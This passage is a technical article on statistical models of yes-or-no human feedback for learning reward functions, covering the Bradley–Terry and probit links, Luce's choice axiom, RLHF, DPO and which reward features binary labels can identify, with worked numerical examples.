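# Logistic and Related Models of Binary Feedback for Learning Reward Functions

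## What does a model of yes-or-no feedback assume?

In reinforcement learning, a machine learning system improves by trial and error, using a number called the reward that measures how well each trial went. The reward function takes an answer, or an attempt at a task, and returns this reward as a real number that is higher for better ones. A programmer can write the reward function for a board game in a line, but nobody knows how to write one for a helpful reply to a question or a robot that scrambles eggs, so researchers estimate it from human judgments. Each judgment usually gives the learning system a single bit, because a person either picks one of two replies or marks one attempt as a pass or a fail.

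Inferring real-valued rewards from yes-or-no judgments requires an assumption about how likely each judgment is, given the rewards. A computer can then search for the reward function that makes the observed judgments most probable. Each of the standard assumptions can be written as a one-line formula, and the oldest dates from the 1920s.

### Scores, labels and the link function

The number r(A) that a reward function gives to an answer or attempt A is its score. In the simplest case the score comes from features, which are measurements of the answer, such as its length or the number of errors in it. Each feature x has a weight w, and the score is the weighted sum:

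r(A) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Learning the reward function then means finding the weights. Reward models for chatbots are much larger but end in the same weighted sum. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual construction, in which engineers attach a small linear layer to a language model's final hidden state, the list of numbers that the network has computed from the whole text. Those numbers are the features. Training adjusts the weights and normally also the network that computes the features.

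The data come in two kinds. A comparison label is one bit recording which of two answers or attempts a judge preferred. A success label is one bit recording whether a single answer or attempt was good, or completed its task. In both cases a link function connects score and label. This is an increasing curve that turns any real number into a probability. The usual choice, partly for convenience, is the logistic function

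σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)),

which equals 0.5 at z = 0, rises to 0.73 at z = 1 and 0.95 at z = 3, and never quite reaches 0 or 1. The two models are

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

P(A succeeds) = σ(r(A)).

The first is the Bradley–Terry model. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change its predictions. In the second, a score of zero means an even chance of success.

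The "logistic link" here is the logistic function, which turns a score into a probability. Statistics textbooks instead use "link function" for its inverse, the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which turns a probability back into a score. A statistician's "logit link" and the logistic link here therefore describe the same model.

The two formulas assume that a single score captures everything about an answer that matters to the judge. They also assume that the same curve holds for every pair and every judge, since neither formula includes a term for the judge. These assumptions leave the model with far fewer free numbers than there are pairs. With 100 answers there are 4,950 pairs, and a model without any structure would give each pair its own probability. The Bradley–Terry model has only 99 free numbers, one fewer than the number of answers, because only the differences between scores affect the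 probabilities.

Because the model gives each item a single score, it can predict choices between pairs that nobody has judged. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, analyzes a taste test of four versions of a product. Tasters made 372 comparisons, but none between the third and fourth versions. Bradley writes the model with positive strengths, which are the exponentials of the scores, so the probability of choosing A over B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. The fitted strengths of the third and fourth versions are 0.229 and 0.143, which implies that tasters would choose the third 62 percent of the time. The model fitted the five tasted pairs well, but no comparisons check its prediction for the sixth, which relies on the assumption that each version has the same strength in every pairing.

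### The logistic loss

We fit the model by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. The input to σ, written z, is a difference of scores for a comparison label and a single score for a success label. The label y is 1 if positive (A preferred, or A succeeded) and 0 if negative. The model gives the observed label probability σ(z) when y = 1 and 1 − σ(z) when y = 0. If we also assume that the labels are independent given the scores, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms.

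Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. The contribution of one label is the logistic loss:

loss = −[ y log σ(z) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(z)) ].

This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the label that occurred. Because 1 − σ(z) = σ(−z), the loss for a comparison simplifies to −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). Programmers also write it as log(1 + exp(r(loser) − r(winner))), and Lambert shows that the two are equal. He also cautions that maximum likelihood means maximizing the average log-probability of the labels, which is a different objective from maximizing their average probability.

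For example, suppose the first feature measures how completely an answer addresses the question, the second measures how much padding it contains, and the current weights are (2, −1). Answer A has features (1, 0.5), so its score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. Answer B has features (0.5, 0.2) and scores 0.8. The difference is 0.7, and σ(0.7) = 0.67, so the model predicts that a judge will prefer A about two times in three. If the judge prefers A, the loss is −log 0.67 = 0.40. If the judge prefers B, it is −log 0.33 = 1.10. If the feedback is instead a success label for A, B's score is not used, and the predicted probability of success is σ(1.5) = 0.82.

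Training reduces the loss by moving the weights a little against the loss's gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. For the logistic loss, the slope with respect to z is σ(z) − y, the prediction minus the label. A comparison label therefore moves the weights along the difference between the two feature lists, here (0.5, 0.3), in proportion to the prediction error. A success label moves them along A's own features. The table shows the result of one step of size 1, starting each time from (2, −1).

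| Label | Probability under the model | Loss | Weights after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers A to B | 0.67 | 0.40 | (2.17, −0.90) |
| Judge prefers B to A | 0.33 | 1.10 | (1.67, −1.20) |
| A succeeds | 0.82 | 0.20 | (2.18, −0.91) |
| A fails | 0.18 | 1.70 | (1.18, −1.41) |

After the first of these steps, the model's probability that a judge prefers A rises from 0.67 to 0.69. After the second, it falls to 0.62, a larger change because that label was less likely under the model. When the judge picks A, the penalty on padding also shrinks from 1 to 0.90, but one label isn't enough to tell whether the judge minds padding less than a penalty of 1 implies or disliked it and chose A anyway. Only further comparisons, between answers that differ in padding and completeness in other proportions, can raise the penalty again.

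### Where the models came from

Psychologists and chess players needed such models before computer scientists did. Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) addressed how to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting. An observer shown the same two specimens again does not always give the same verdict. Thurstone therefore assumed that each specimen produces an impression that varies around a typical value in a normal distribution, and that the observer reports whichever impression is stronger at that moment. In his simplest case, the probability of a preference is the cumulative normal curve applied to the difference in scale values. This curve is known as the probit link and is the closest alternative to the logistic function.

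The mathematician Ernst Zermelo derived the logistic version in a paper cited as both 1928 and 1929, while rating chess players in tournaments where some pairs had met more often than others. He gave each player a positive strength, set the chance of a win to the player's strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths, and looked for the strengths that made the recorded results most probable. Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928* shows that taking logarithms of the strengths turns this formula into an ordinary logistic regression. Modern chess's Elo ratings use the same model, though Elo may never have seen Zermelo's paper. Few people had, and the subject lay mostly dormant for about 25 years, until Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula again in 1952. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023), the model owes its name to their independent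 rediscovery. Bradley had come to it from taste and smell testing, where the senses tire quickly and people judge best with few samples in front of them. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bradley Terry model*, A. Springall later added features by making the logarithm of each strength a weighted sum of measured variables. The worked example uses this linear score.

An earlier form of the model for success labels comes from educational testing. Rasch (1961), in *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology*, modeled the chance that a given person answers a given intelligence-test item correctly, using one parameter for the person and one for the item. In the notation of *An Individualistic Approach to Item Analysis*, this chance is ξε/(1 + ξε), where ξ belongs to the person and ε measures how easy the item is. It equals σ(log ξ + log ε), a logistic function of the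 sum of a person term and an item term. It is also the Bradley–Terry probability that a person of strength ξ beats an item of strength 1/ε.

### From a fitted reward to a trained policy

A reward function is usually learned to train a policy, the rule or trained model that chooses actions or answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea of learning a policy from comparisons to two groups who proposed it independently in 2011. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made it work at scale, training simulated robots and Atari players without showing them the true reward. People compared pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, cut from trajectories, where a trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions in one attempt. They usually took 3 to 5 seconds to say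 which clip was better. A neural network predicted a reward for every moment, and the sum of these rewards over a clip was the clip's score. The researchers fitted the network with the logistic loss. Meanwhile, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained the policy on the predicted reward, and the policy's new behavior supplied the next clips.

Between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback was enough to learn most of the tasks. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* reports that a backflip, a behavior with no obvious reward formula, took 900 bits of feedback. The pure Bradley–Terry model did not quite suit the human data. Its logistic curve has the error rate falling toward zero as one clip becomes far better than the other, but people make mistakes at some constant rate even then. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10 percent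 of the time.

Language models now go through a similar process, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set out in two steps. Developers first fit a reward model to comparisons between pairs of answers to the same prompt. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, less a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the version that existed before this training. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. A coefficient β sets its strength, and the ideal solution has a simple form:

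π(y given x) ∝ π_ref(y given x) × exp(r(x, y)/β),

where π is the policy's probability of answer y to prompt x and π_ref is the reference model's. The size of a score difference matters here as well as its sign. If A and B from the worked example were two answers to one prompt, their difference of 0.7 would double the odds of A over B at β = 1, and multiply them by about 1,100 at β = 0.1.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this formula to do without the separate reward model. Solving it for the reward gives

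r(x, y) = β log( π(y given x) / π_ref(y given x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The last term is infeasible to compute because it involves a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the term cancels. This leaves a logistic loss whose scores come from the language model's own probabilities. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons with this loss, and the reward is implied by how far the model has moved from the reference. DPO doesn't require reinforcement learning or generating new answers during training.

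Each DPO step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, in proportion to the same prediction error that set the step sizes in the table. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

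## Why is the logistic curve the usual choice?

Reward-model training and DPO both use the logistic function, but Thurstone's normal curve would also work, as would any other curve that is increasing and symmetric. Symmetric here means that the chance that A beats B and the chance that B beats A add up to one. Kaufmann and colleagues treat these two properties as the minimum requirements for a link function on comparisons. The logistic function is the usual choice mainly because it makes the mathematics easy. Several theories of choice also lead to it, though comparisons between pairs can't confirm the best known of them.

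### Scores plus noise

Thurstone's idea that an impression varies around a typical value gives a general recipe for links. Economists call it a random utility model. Each option's total is its score plus a random noise term ε, and the judge picks the option with the larger total. The judge therefore prefers A when

r(A) + ε_A > r(B) + ε_B, or equivalently when ε_B − ε_A < r(A) − r(B).

The probability of preferring A is the probability that the noise difference is less than the score difference. The link function is therefore the cumulative distribution function of the noise difference, so choosing a link function means choosing a distribution for the noise difference.

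Suppose the two noise terms are independent and normal, each with standard deviation s. Their difference is also normal, with standard deviation s√2, so

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (r(A) − r(B)) / (s√2) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. This is the probit link.

The logistic link comes from the Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use for the largest of many random quantities, such as a year's highest flood. Its cumulative distribution function is exp(−exp(−x)), and it is lopsided, with large positive values more common than large negative ones. A short derivation, which *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) uses, goes through waiting times. If T is a random waiting time with an exponential distribution of rate 1, then −log T has the Gumbel distribution. An option's total is then

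r − log T = −log( T × exp(−r) ),

and the largest total belongs to the option with the smallest T × exp(−r). That quantity is itself an exponential waiting time, with rate exp(r). The judgment has become a race between two alarm clocks, and the chance that A's clock rings first is A's share of the combined rate:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / ( exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) ) = σ(r(A) − r(B)).

With more than two options, the race works the same way, and each option's probability of winning is its share of the total rate.

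A third link, common in theoretical work, is linear. If the noise difference is uniform between −1 and 1, the probability of preferring A is (1 + d)/2 for a score difference d in that range, and 0 or 1 outside it. No two independent noise terms with the same distribution have a uniform difference (two uniform terms give a triangular one), so this model has to add noise to the comparison as a whole instead of to each score separately. Any label that contradicts a score difference above 1 has probability zero and an infinite loss, so one mistaken label can rule out the correct reward function.

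*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* repeats a 1967 argument by Thompson and Singh about when to expect Gumbel noise rather than normal noise. They treated a sensation as the result of many small stimuli. If the mind averages the stimuli, the sensation is approximately normal, and if it registers only the strongest one, the sensation follows a Gumbel distribution for many common kinds of stimulus. This is a reasonable account of loudness or smell, but it is harder to say what the stimuli would be when somebody compares two answers to a legal question.

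The Gumbel distribution has a clear computational advantage, since most other noise distributions leave an integral with no simple formula. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that learns a probability distribution for each answer's quality. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which every distribution is a Gumbel of fixed shape. The general version would need random sampling to compute its loss, so the researchers replaced continuous quality with a finite rating scale and summed over pairs of ratings. They report accuracy 2.9 to 7.4 percent better than earlier reward models. But the compared systems use different underlying language models, so the gain isn't evidence against Gumbel noise in particular.

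Noise also has a scale, which *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) sets separately for each prompt as q. The probability of preferring A to B becomes σ((r(A) − r(B))/q), so a score difference of 1 means a 73 percent preference when q = 1 and 62 percent when q = 2. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the same adjustment as a rationality coefficient that multiplies the scores and is larger for more reliable judges.

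### Luce's choice axiom

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce arrived at the logistic formula without any noise. His choice axiom restricts the choice probabilities themselves: the odds between two options must not depend on what else is on offer. If T is the full set of options and S is a smaller set taken from it, the axiom requires

p_S(i) = p_T(i) / (sum of p_T(k) over all k in S),

where p_S(i) is the probability of choosing i when the options are those in S.

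Suppose people offered coffee, tea and milk choose coffee 50 percent of the time, tea 30 percent and milk 20 percent. If the milk runs out, the axiom implies coffee's share becomes 50/80, or 62.5 percent. In general, each option's probability in the full set serves as its strength in the Bradley–Terry model, and the logarithm of that strength is its score. The scores for coffee and tea are −0.69 and −1.20, which differ by 0.51, and σ(0.51) is again 0.625.

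Luce meant the axiom for simple decisions. He thought that in complicated ones, people first narrow the options to a category and then choose within it, and the result probably depends on which categories they use.

### What pairs reveal about the noise

Gumbel noise and Luce's axiom give the same probabilities for choices from sets of any size. However, Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, showed that people's choices between pairs can follow the logistic curve even if their noise is not Gumbel.

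Pairwise comparisons depend only on the distribution of the difference between two noise terms, and different noise distributions can give the same difference. The simplest example is a reversed Gumbel distribution, in which large negative values are more common than large positive ones. Reversing both noise terms only swaps their roles in the subtraction, so the difference is still logistic. Other examples are stranger, including one R. G. Laha constructed in 1964 whose formula fills at least a page. Fourier analysis explains why these examples exist. It breaks a distribution into waves, each with an amplitude and a phase. When we subtract one random quantity from an independent copy of itself, the phases cancel and only the amplitudes affect the result. Noise distributions that differ only in their phases therefore produce the same link function.

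The normal distribution is an exception, because Harald Cramér proved in 1936 that if the difference of two independent quantities is normal, each of them must be normal too. We could therefore conclude from exact probit probabilities on pairs that the noise is normal, whereas Gumbel noise is only one of several kinds that would produce exact logistic probabilities.

Choices among three options can distinguish noise distributions that give identical results for pairs. Suppose options A, B and C have scores of log 4, 0 and 0. In a paired choice, A beats B or C 80 percent of the time under both Gumbel noise and reversed Gumbel noise, which is the same distribution flipped left to right. When all three are on offer, A wins 67 percent of the time with Gumbel noise and 71 percent with reversed Gumbel noise. An experimenter would need about 450 three-way choices for that gap to be twice its standard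 error.

Yellott proved that this holds generally. If the noise terms are independent and share one distribution, only Gumbel noise satisfies Luce's axiom on sets of three. The textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009) credits the economist Daniel McFadden with a similar result from 1974. Yellott also conjectured that choices among three options would distinguish any two noise distributions, but in a later note he and a coauthor found two different distributions that predict the same choices for every set of three. The result for Gumbel noise still holds, but it depends on independence, because noise that all the options share cancels out of every choice and can't be detected from the data.

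Yellott gave another reason to single out the Gumbel distribution. Suppose a tray holds equal numbers of identical cups of coffee, cups of tea and glasses of milk. It seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should not depend on how many of each drink there are. Within random utility models, only Gumbel noise guarantees this. For each drink, only the copy with the largest noise term can be chosen, and the largest of several Gumbel terms is also Gumbel, with the same spread but shifted upward. The shift is the same for all three drinks, so their shares stay the same. With normal noise, the spread of the largest term shrinks as copies are added, so score differences matter more and the favorite's share grows.

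The same asymmetry causes a problem when the judge has to name the worst option. Suppose options A, B and C have scores log 4, 0 and 0, and the judge picks the smallest total of score and noise. With Gumbel noise, the judge names A as the worst 6.7 percent of the time. The natural reversed form of Luce's rule, which replaces each strength with its reciprocal, gives 11.1 percent. Luce had already proved that no noise distribution satisfies the axiom for both best and worst choices, except in the trivial case where all options are equally likely. Yellott gets around this by flipping the signs of the scores and leaving the noise unchanged.

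Most reward models learn only from pairs, so Gumbel noise affects their predictions only through the difference between two noise terms, which follows a logistic distribution. A developer can therefore use the Bradley–Terry model on pairs without committing to a particular account of how the judge thinks.

### Adding log-odds

With the logistic link, odds also multiply along a chain of comparisons, so log-odds add. If judges prefer A to B with odds of 2 to 1, and B to C with odds of 3 to 1, the Bradley–Terry model gives odds of 6 to 1 for A over C. People can check this property directly from the probabilities.

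This rule is enough to recover the whole model. Pick any item as a reference and define every other item's score as its log-odds against the reference. Adding log-odds along the chain from A to the reference and on to B gives r(A) − r(B), and applying σ to that difference gives back the probability. Other links have chain rules of their own, which add up different transformations of the probabilities. For the chain above they predict the following chances that A beats C:

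| Link | Chance that A beats C |
|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.857 |
| Probit | 0.865 |
| Linear | 0.917 |
| Laplace | 0.833 |

The last row assumes that the noise difference follows a Laplace distribution, which is sharply peaked. Yellott showed that this distribution gives the same pair probabilities as a threshold model of choice that R. Dawkins proposed in 1969. The logistic and probit predictions are so close that telling them apart would take about 7,000 comparisons of A with C, even if we knew the other two probabilities exactly.

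The rule of adding log-odds also explains why the logistic model needs so little bookkeeping. Statisticians call a summary of the data sufficient if it contains everything the data can tell us about the parameters. In the Bradley–Terry model, once we know which pairs met and how often, each item's total number of wins is sufficient. The converse holds too, by an argument that *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* attributes to Bühlmann and Huber. Suppose A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Reversing all three results leaves every item with one win, so if win totals are sufficient, the two sets of results must be equally probable:

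P(A beats B) × P(B beats C) × P(C beats A) = P(B beats A) × P(C beats B) × P(A beats C).

Rearranging this gives the rule that odds multiply along a chain, and hence the logistic link.

One consequence that may look odd is that an upset counts no more than any other win when every team faces the same opponents. Suppose five teams all play each other once. Team A beats B, C and D but loses to E, and E loses all its other matches. Team D's only win is against E. The fitted strengths of D and E are exactly equal, although E beat a team that finished joint first and D beat a team that finished joint last.

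When scores are weighted sums of features, the sufficient summary is a list of totals. Write x for the list of features, or of feature differences, whose weighted sum is z, the input to σ. The log-probability of the whole dataset is

sum of y × z − sum of log(1 + exp(z)).

The labels y appear only in the first sum, so we need only each feature's total over the positive labels and the list of what the judges saw. The best-fitting weights make each feature's predicted total equal its observed total, for the same reason that the slope of the loss is the prediction minus the label.

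Another argument for the logistic curve uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain a set of probabilities is. Among all the pair probabilities that make each item's expected number of wins equal its actual number, the Bradley–Terry probabilities have the highest entropy, so using them adds the fewest assumptions beyond those totals. Luce doubted that maximizing entropy had much to do with how people choose.

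### A convex loss, and the case for the probit

The logistic loss is convex in z, meaning its graph never curves downward. In the linear model z is a weighted sum, so the total loss is also convex in the weights, and any minimum that training finds is the lowest one. This guarantee does not hold for reward models built on large neural networks when training also adjusts the features, because the score is then no longer linear in the parameters.

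The probit loss is also convex, but probit log-odds don't add along a chain, and win totals are not sufficient statistics for a probit model, because the likelihood depends on which opponents the wins came against. The strongest argument for the probit is that it combines well with other normal distributions, which matters when a learning system has to track its uncertainty about the scores.

A common tool for this is the Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions under which the scores of any finite list of options are jointly normal. Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake (2026), in *CUPID in the Model Zoo*, used one to help people pick a language model from a large pool. The user compares two models' answers at a time, and the system chooses the next pair so as to learn the user's tastes within a budget. After each comparison it approximates its beliefs about the scores by a normal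 distribution. The predicted chance that the user prefers A to B is then

Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(2s² + v) ),

where μ_A and μ_B are the estimated scores, s is the standard deviation of the judge's noise on each option, and v is the variance that remains in the system's estimate of the score difference. Uncertainty about the scores simply adds to the judge's noise. For example, if 2s² = 1 and the estimated difference is 1, the predicted chance is 84 percent when the scores are certain and 69 percent when v = 3. Averaging a logistic function over a normal distribution gives no such formula, and programmers have to approximate it.

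*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses normal noise in a reward model that gives each answer its own mean and standard deviation, so that the model can represent an answer to which people's reactions vary widely. To compare two answers, the model divides the difference between their means by the square root of their summed variances and applies Φ to the result.

### Predictions that do not depend on the curve

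These models satisfy weak and strong stochastic transitivity for every increasing, symmetric link. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if judges prefer A to B at least half the time, and B to C at least half the time, they also prefer A to C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity also requires the preference for A over C to be at least as strong as the stronger of the other two. For example, if judges prefer A to B 60 percent of the time and B to C 70 percent of the time, they must prefer A to C at least 70 percent of the time.

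This holds because the score difference between A and C is the sum of the other two differences, both nonnegative, and is therefore at least as large as either. An increasing link preserves that order. In this example, the logistic link makes a sharper prediction of 78 percent.

These conditions let researchers test the idea of a single score before they choose a curve. If A beats C only 65 percent of the time, replacing the logistic link with the probit won't help. The same is true of a majority cycle, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

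A model can violate the strong condition if its probabilities depend on more than the score difference. Suppose answers A, B and C have mean scores of 2, 1 and 0, with normal noise of standard deviation 3 for A and 0.5 for the other two, as the variance-aware model allows. B then beats C 92 percent of the time, but A beats C only 74 percent of the time because reactions to A vary much more. The weak condition still holds, since the answer with the higher mean in any pair wins more than half the time.

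### How the curves treat surprises

Dividing the scores by 1.7 before applying Φ puts the probit link on the same scale as the logistic link, and the two curves are then close together. At a score difference of 1, the better option has a 0.73 chance of winning under the logistic link and 0.72 under the rescaled probit. At a difference of 2, both give 0.88. The two fitted models are usually very similar in practice, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*.

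The curves diverge in the tails, where one option is far better than the other. The table shows the probability of the unexpected label (a win for the lower-scoring option) and the loss when that label occurs. The last two columns show the lapse model, which assumes, as Christiano and colleagues did, that 10 percent of answers are random.

| Score difference | Logistic: probability | Logistic: loss | Probit: probability | Probit: loss | Lapse: probability | Lapse: loss |
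|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 1.3 | 0.28 | 1.3 | 0.29 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 3.0 | 0.039 | 3.2 | 0.093 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 5.0 | 0.0016 | 6.4 | 0.056 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 10.0 | 0.000000002 | 20.0 | 0.050 | 3.0 |

The loss from an unexpected label grows in proportion to the score difference under the logistic link, and roughly with its square under the probit. At a difference of 5, the unexpected label is about four times as likely under the logistic link as under the probit. At a difference of 10, its loss is 10 under the logistic link and 20 under the probit.

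The slope of the loss determines how strongly a label affects the weights during training. Under the logistic link, the slope never exceeds 1, however surprising the label. Under the rescaled probit, the slope for an unexpected label is 1.9 at a score difference of 5 and 3.6 at a difference of 10. A few odd labels therefore shift a probit fit more than a logistic one. This is appropriate if the noise is normal, because such labels are then strong evidence that the scores are wrong, but it makes the fit worse if the labeler simply made a mistake.

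The lapse model deals with wrong clicks directly. If a fraction λ of the labels are random, the probability of preferring A becomes

P(A preferred to B) = λ/2 + (1 − λ) × σ(r(A) − r(B)).

With λ = 0.1 the probability stays between 0.05 and 0.95, so the loss on any one label is at most −log 0.05 = 3.0. An unexpected label also has less influence on the fit as it becomes more surprising. The slope of its loss is 0.61 at a difference of 1, 0.11 at 5 and less than 0.001 at 10, where the label is almost certainly a lapse under the model. Kaufmann and colleagues compare this to Huber's contamination model in statistics, where a small share of the data comes from an unrelated source.

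Lowering the rationality coefficient stretches the logistic curve horizontally, which makes close comparisons noisier, but unlike the lapse model's curve, it still approaches 0 and 1 as the reward difference grows. The lapse model is still increasing and symmetric, so it satisfies both forms of stochastic transitivity.

This protection comes from an upper limit on the loss, and a loss with an upper limit can't be convex. In the linear model, training may therefore stop at a minimum that is not the lowest. The ceiling on the predicted probability can also cause trouble when the assumed lapse rate is too high. If judges prefer A to B 98 times out of 100 and the ceiling is 0.95, no finite score difference reproduces that frequency, and the fit keeps pushing the two scores apart.

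### An asymmetric link for success labels

The link function for comparisons must be symmetric because swapping A and B must turn the probability p into 1 − p. A success label has no pair to swap, so its link function need not be symmetric.

Random utility again suggests an alternative. Suppose an attempt succeeds when its score plus Gumbel noise exceeds a fixed bar, which we can place at zero. The probability of success is then

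P(A succeeds) = 1 − exp(−exp(r(A))).

Statisticians call this the complementary log-log link. The same setup gives the logistic link only if the bar also has independent Gumbel noise, as if the attempt were competing against an opponent.

The complementary log-log link suits tasks in which one hit is enough for success. Suppose the number of hits in an attempt follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent rare events, with mean exp(r(A)). The link then gives the probability of at least one hit. A score of zero means a 63 percent chance of success instead of 50 percent, and the curve approaches 1 much faster than it approaches 0. An unexpected success at a score of −3 gives a loss of about 3, roughly the same as under the logistic link, but an unexpected failure at a score of +3 gives a loss of about 20. A developer who chooses this link should therefore be confident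 that the failure labels are correct.

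## Which features of a reward can binary labels identify?

If two reward functions imply the same probabilities for all labels, they fit every dataset equally well, so collecting more labels cannot show which is correct. Statisticians call a feature of the reward identified if it is the same for all reward functions that match the true label probabilities. Which features are identified depends on the kind of label, what the judges compared, and how often the judges disagree with one another.

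### The level of the scores

Comparisons do not identify the level of the scores, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the differences between them. Judges usually compare answers to the same prompt, so each prompt's scores could be shifted by their own constant without changing the model's predictions for these comparisons. If a trained reward model gives a poem a score of 4 and a solution to an equation a score of 2, the comparisons therefore do not show that the poem answers its prompt better.

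Success labels, unlike preference labels, identify the level of the reward. In the earlier example, adding 10 to the scores of 1.5 and 0.8 doesn't change the probability that a judge prefers A, but it raises both probabilities of success above 0.9999, which a handful of failures would contradict.

When researchers have only comparisons, they set the level of the reward by convention. They can give a reference answer a known score, usually zero, and Zeng and colleagues note that this makes the maximum likelihood reward unique. They can also make the scores for each prompt sum to zero. For example, scores of 1.5 and 0.8 become 0.7 and 0 with B as the reference answer, or 0.35 and −0.35 under the sum-to-zero rule.

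DPO's built-in convention is to drop the part of the implied reward that depends only on the prompt. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) writes this part as β log Z(x), where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y given x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over all answers y. Dropping it sets the reward's level for each prompt so that Z(x) = 1.

For a chatbot, any of these choices leads to the same ideal policy. Adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt multiplies every term in the formula for that policy by the same factor, which cancels when we rescale the probabilities to add up to one.

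The level matters in tasks where the policy can influence how long an attempt lasts. Suppose a robot receives −1 for every step until it reaches a door, so the best policy reaches the door as quickly as possible. If we add 2 to the reward for every step, the best policy stays away from the door and collects +1 forever. But when people compare 20-step clips, the change adds 40 to both totals, so the predicted preferences stay the same. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that this ambiguity can arise in tasks that end on success or failure, as many common tasks do.

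Comparing clips of different lengths removes this ambiguity. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what judges' comparisons would identify if they were unlimited and the noise were logistic with a known scale. If the comparisons cover clips of any length, including a single step against no step at all, they identify the entire reward function except its values on steps that can't occur.

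Labels that compare only complete trajectories from the start leave more of the reward undetermined. We can then add γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step, where Φ is a function of the state and γ is the discount factor, which makes later steps count for less. Along a trajectory these additions cancel, leaving only −Φ(starting state). If Φ has the same value at every possible start, all trajectories shift by the same constant and the comparisons don't change. Researchers call this potential shaping, and it never alters which policies are best.

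When the score is a weighted sum of features, comparisons identify a feature's weight only if they vary that feature independently of the others. The length of the prompt is the same for both answers, so its weight has no effect on the score difference. Comparisons also can't separate the weights of two features that always change in the same proportion. Answers A and B differ by 0.5 in completeness and 0.3 in padding, and the weights (2, −1), (1.4, 0) and (0.8, 1) all give a score difference of 0.7. If every pair in the dataset differed in this proportion, we couldn't tell whether judges dislike padding, ignore it or enjoy it, and a policy trained with the weights (0.8, 1) would learn to pad its answers even if judges disliked it.

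### The unit of the scale

Binary labels identify the size of a score difference only relative to the judges' noise. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, divide the score difference by a noise scale, ω. Doubling every score and doubling ω leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Most reward modeling sets ω = 1, so scores are measured in units of the judges' noise.

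An equivalent convention fixes the length of the weight vector at 1 and estimates ω instead. This turns the weights (2, −1) into (0.89, −0.45), with ω = 0.45. Theoretical work often sets an upper bound on the weights. This keeps the fitted scores finite when the labels alone would let them grow without limit, but it doesn't fix the unit.

The unit doesn't affect which answer scores highest, but it does affect training that trades reward against staying near a reference model, because the ideal policy depends on r/β. Suppose a developer replaces the judges with others who are half as noisy. A pair of answers that used to split the judges 73 to 27 now splits them 88 to 12, and the fitted reward difference rises from 1 to 2, although the answers are the same. At β = 0.5, the ideal policy under the old labels multiplies the reference model's odds of the better answer by 7.4, and under the new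 labels by 55. The developer would have to double β to get the old policy back.

Noise can also differ between kinds of prompts. If judges agree less about poems than about arithmetic, the fitted reward differences between poems are smaller, so with a single β the policy changes less on poems.

Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons from perfectly consistent judges identify only the order of the options' rewards. When judges' choices have logistic noise, the comparisons also identify the sizes of the gaps between rewards, because judges pick the worse option more often when the gap is small. This result depends on knowing the exact form of the noise, so it would not carry over to an unknown link function.

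Knowing the order of the rewards is enough to choose between guaranteed outcomes, but not between gambles. Suppose three outcomes have rewards of 0, 1 and 1.5. A guaranteed 1 is better than a coin flip between the worst and best outcomes, which has an average reward of 0.75. If the best outcome has a reward of 10 instead, the coin flip averages 5 and becomes the better choice. Noiseless comparisons of the three outcomes produce the same labels in both cases.

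### Nearly unanimous labels

The logistic model infers the gap between two answers' scores from how often judges disagree, so it estimates the gap poorly when they hardly disagree. If many people compare the same two answers and nothing else constrains the scores, the fitted gap is the log-odds of the observed win rate.

| Wins for A | Fitted gap |
|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 0.4 |
| 9 of 10 | 2.2 |
| 99 of 100 | 4.6 |
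| 999 of 1,000 | 6.9 |
| 10 of 10 | infinite |

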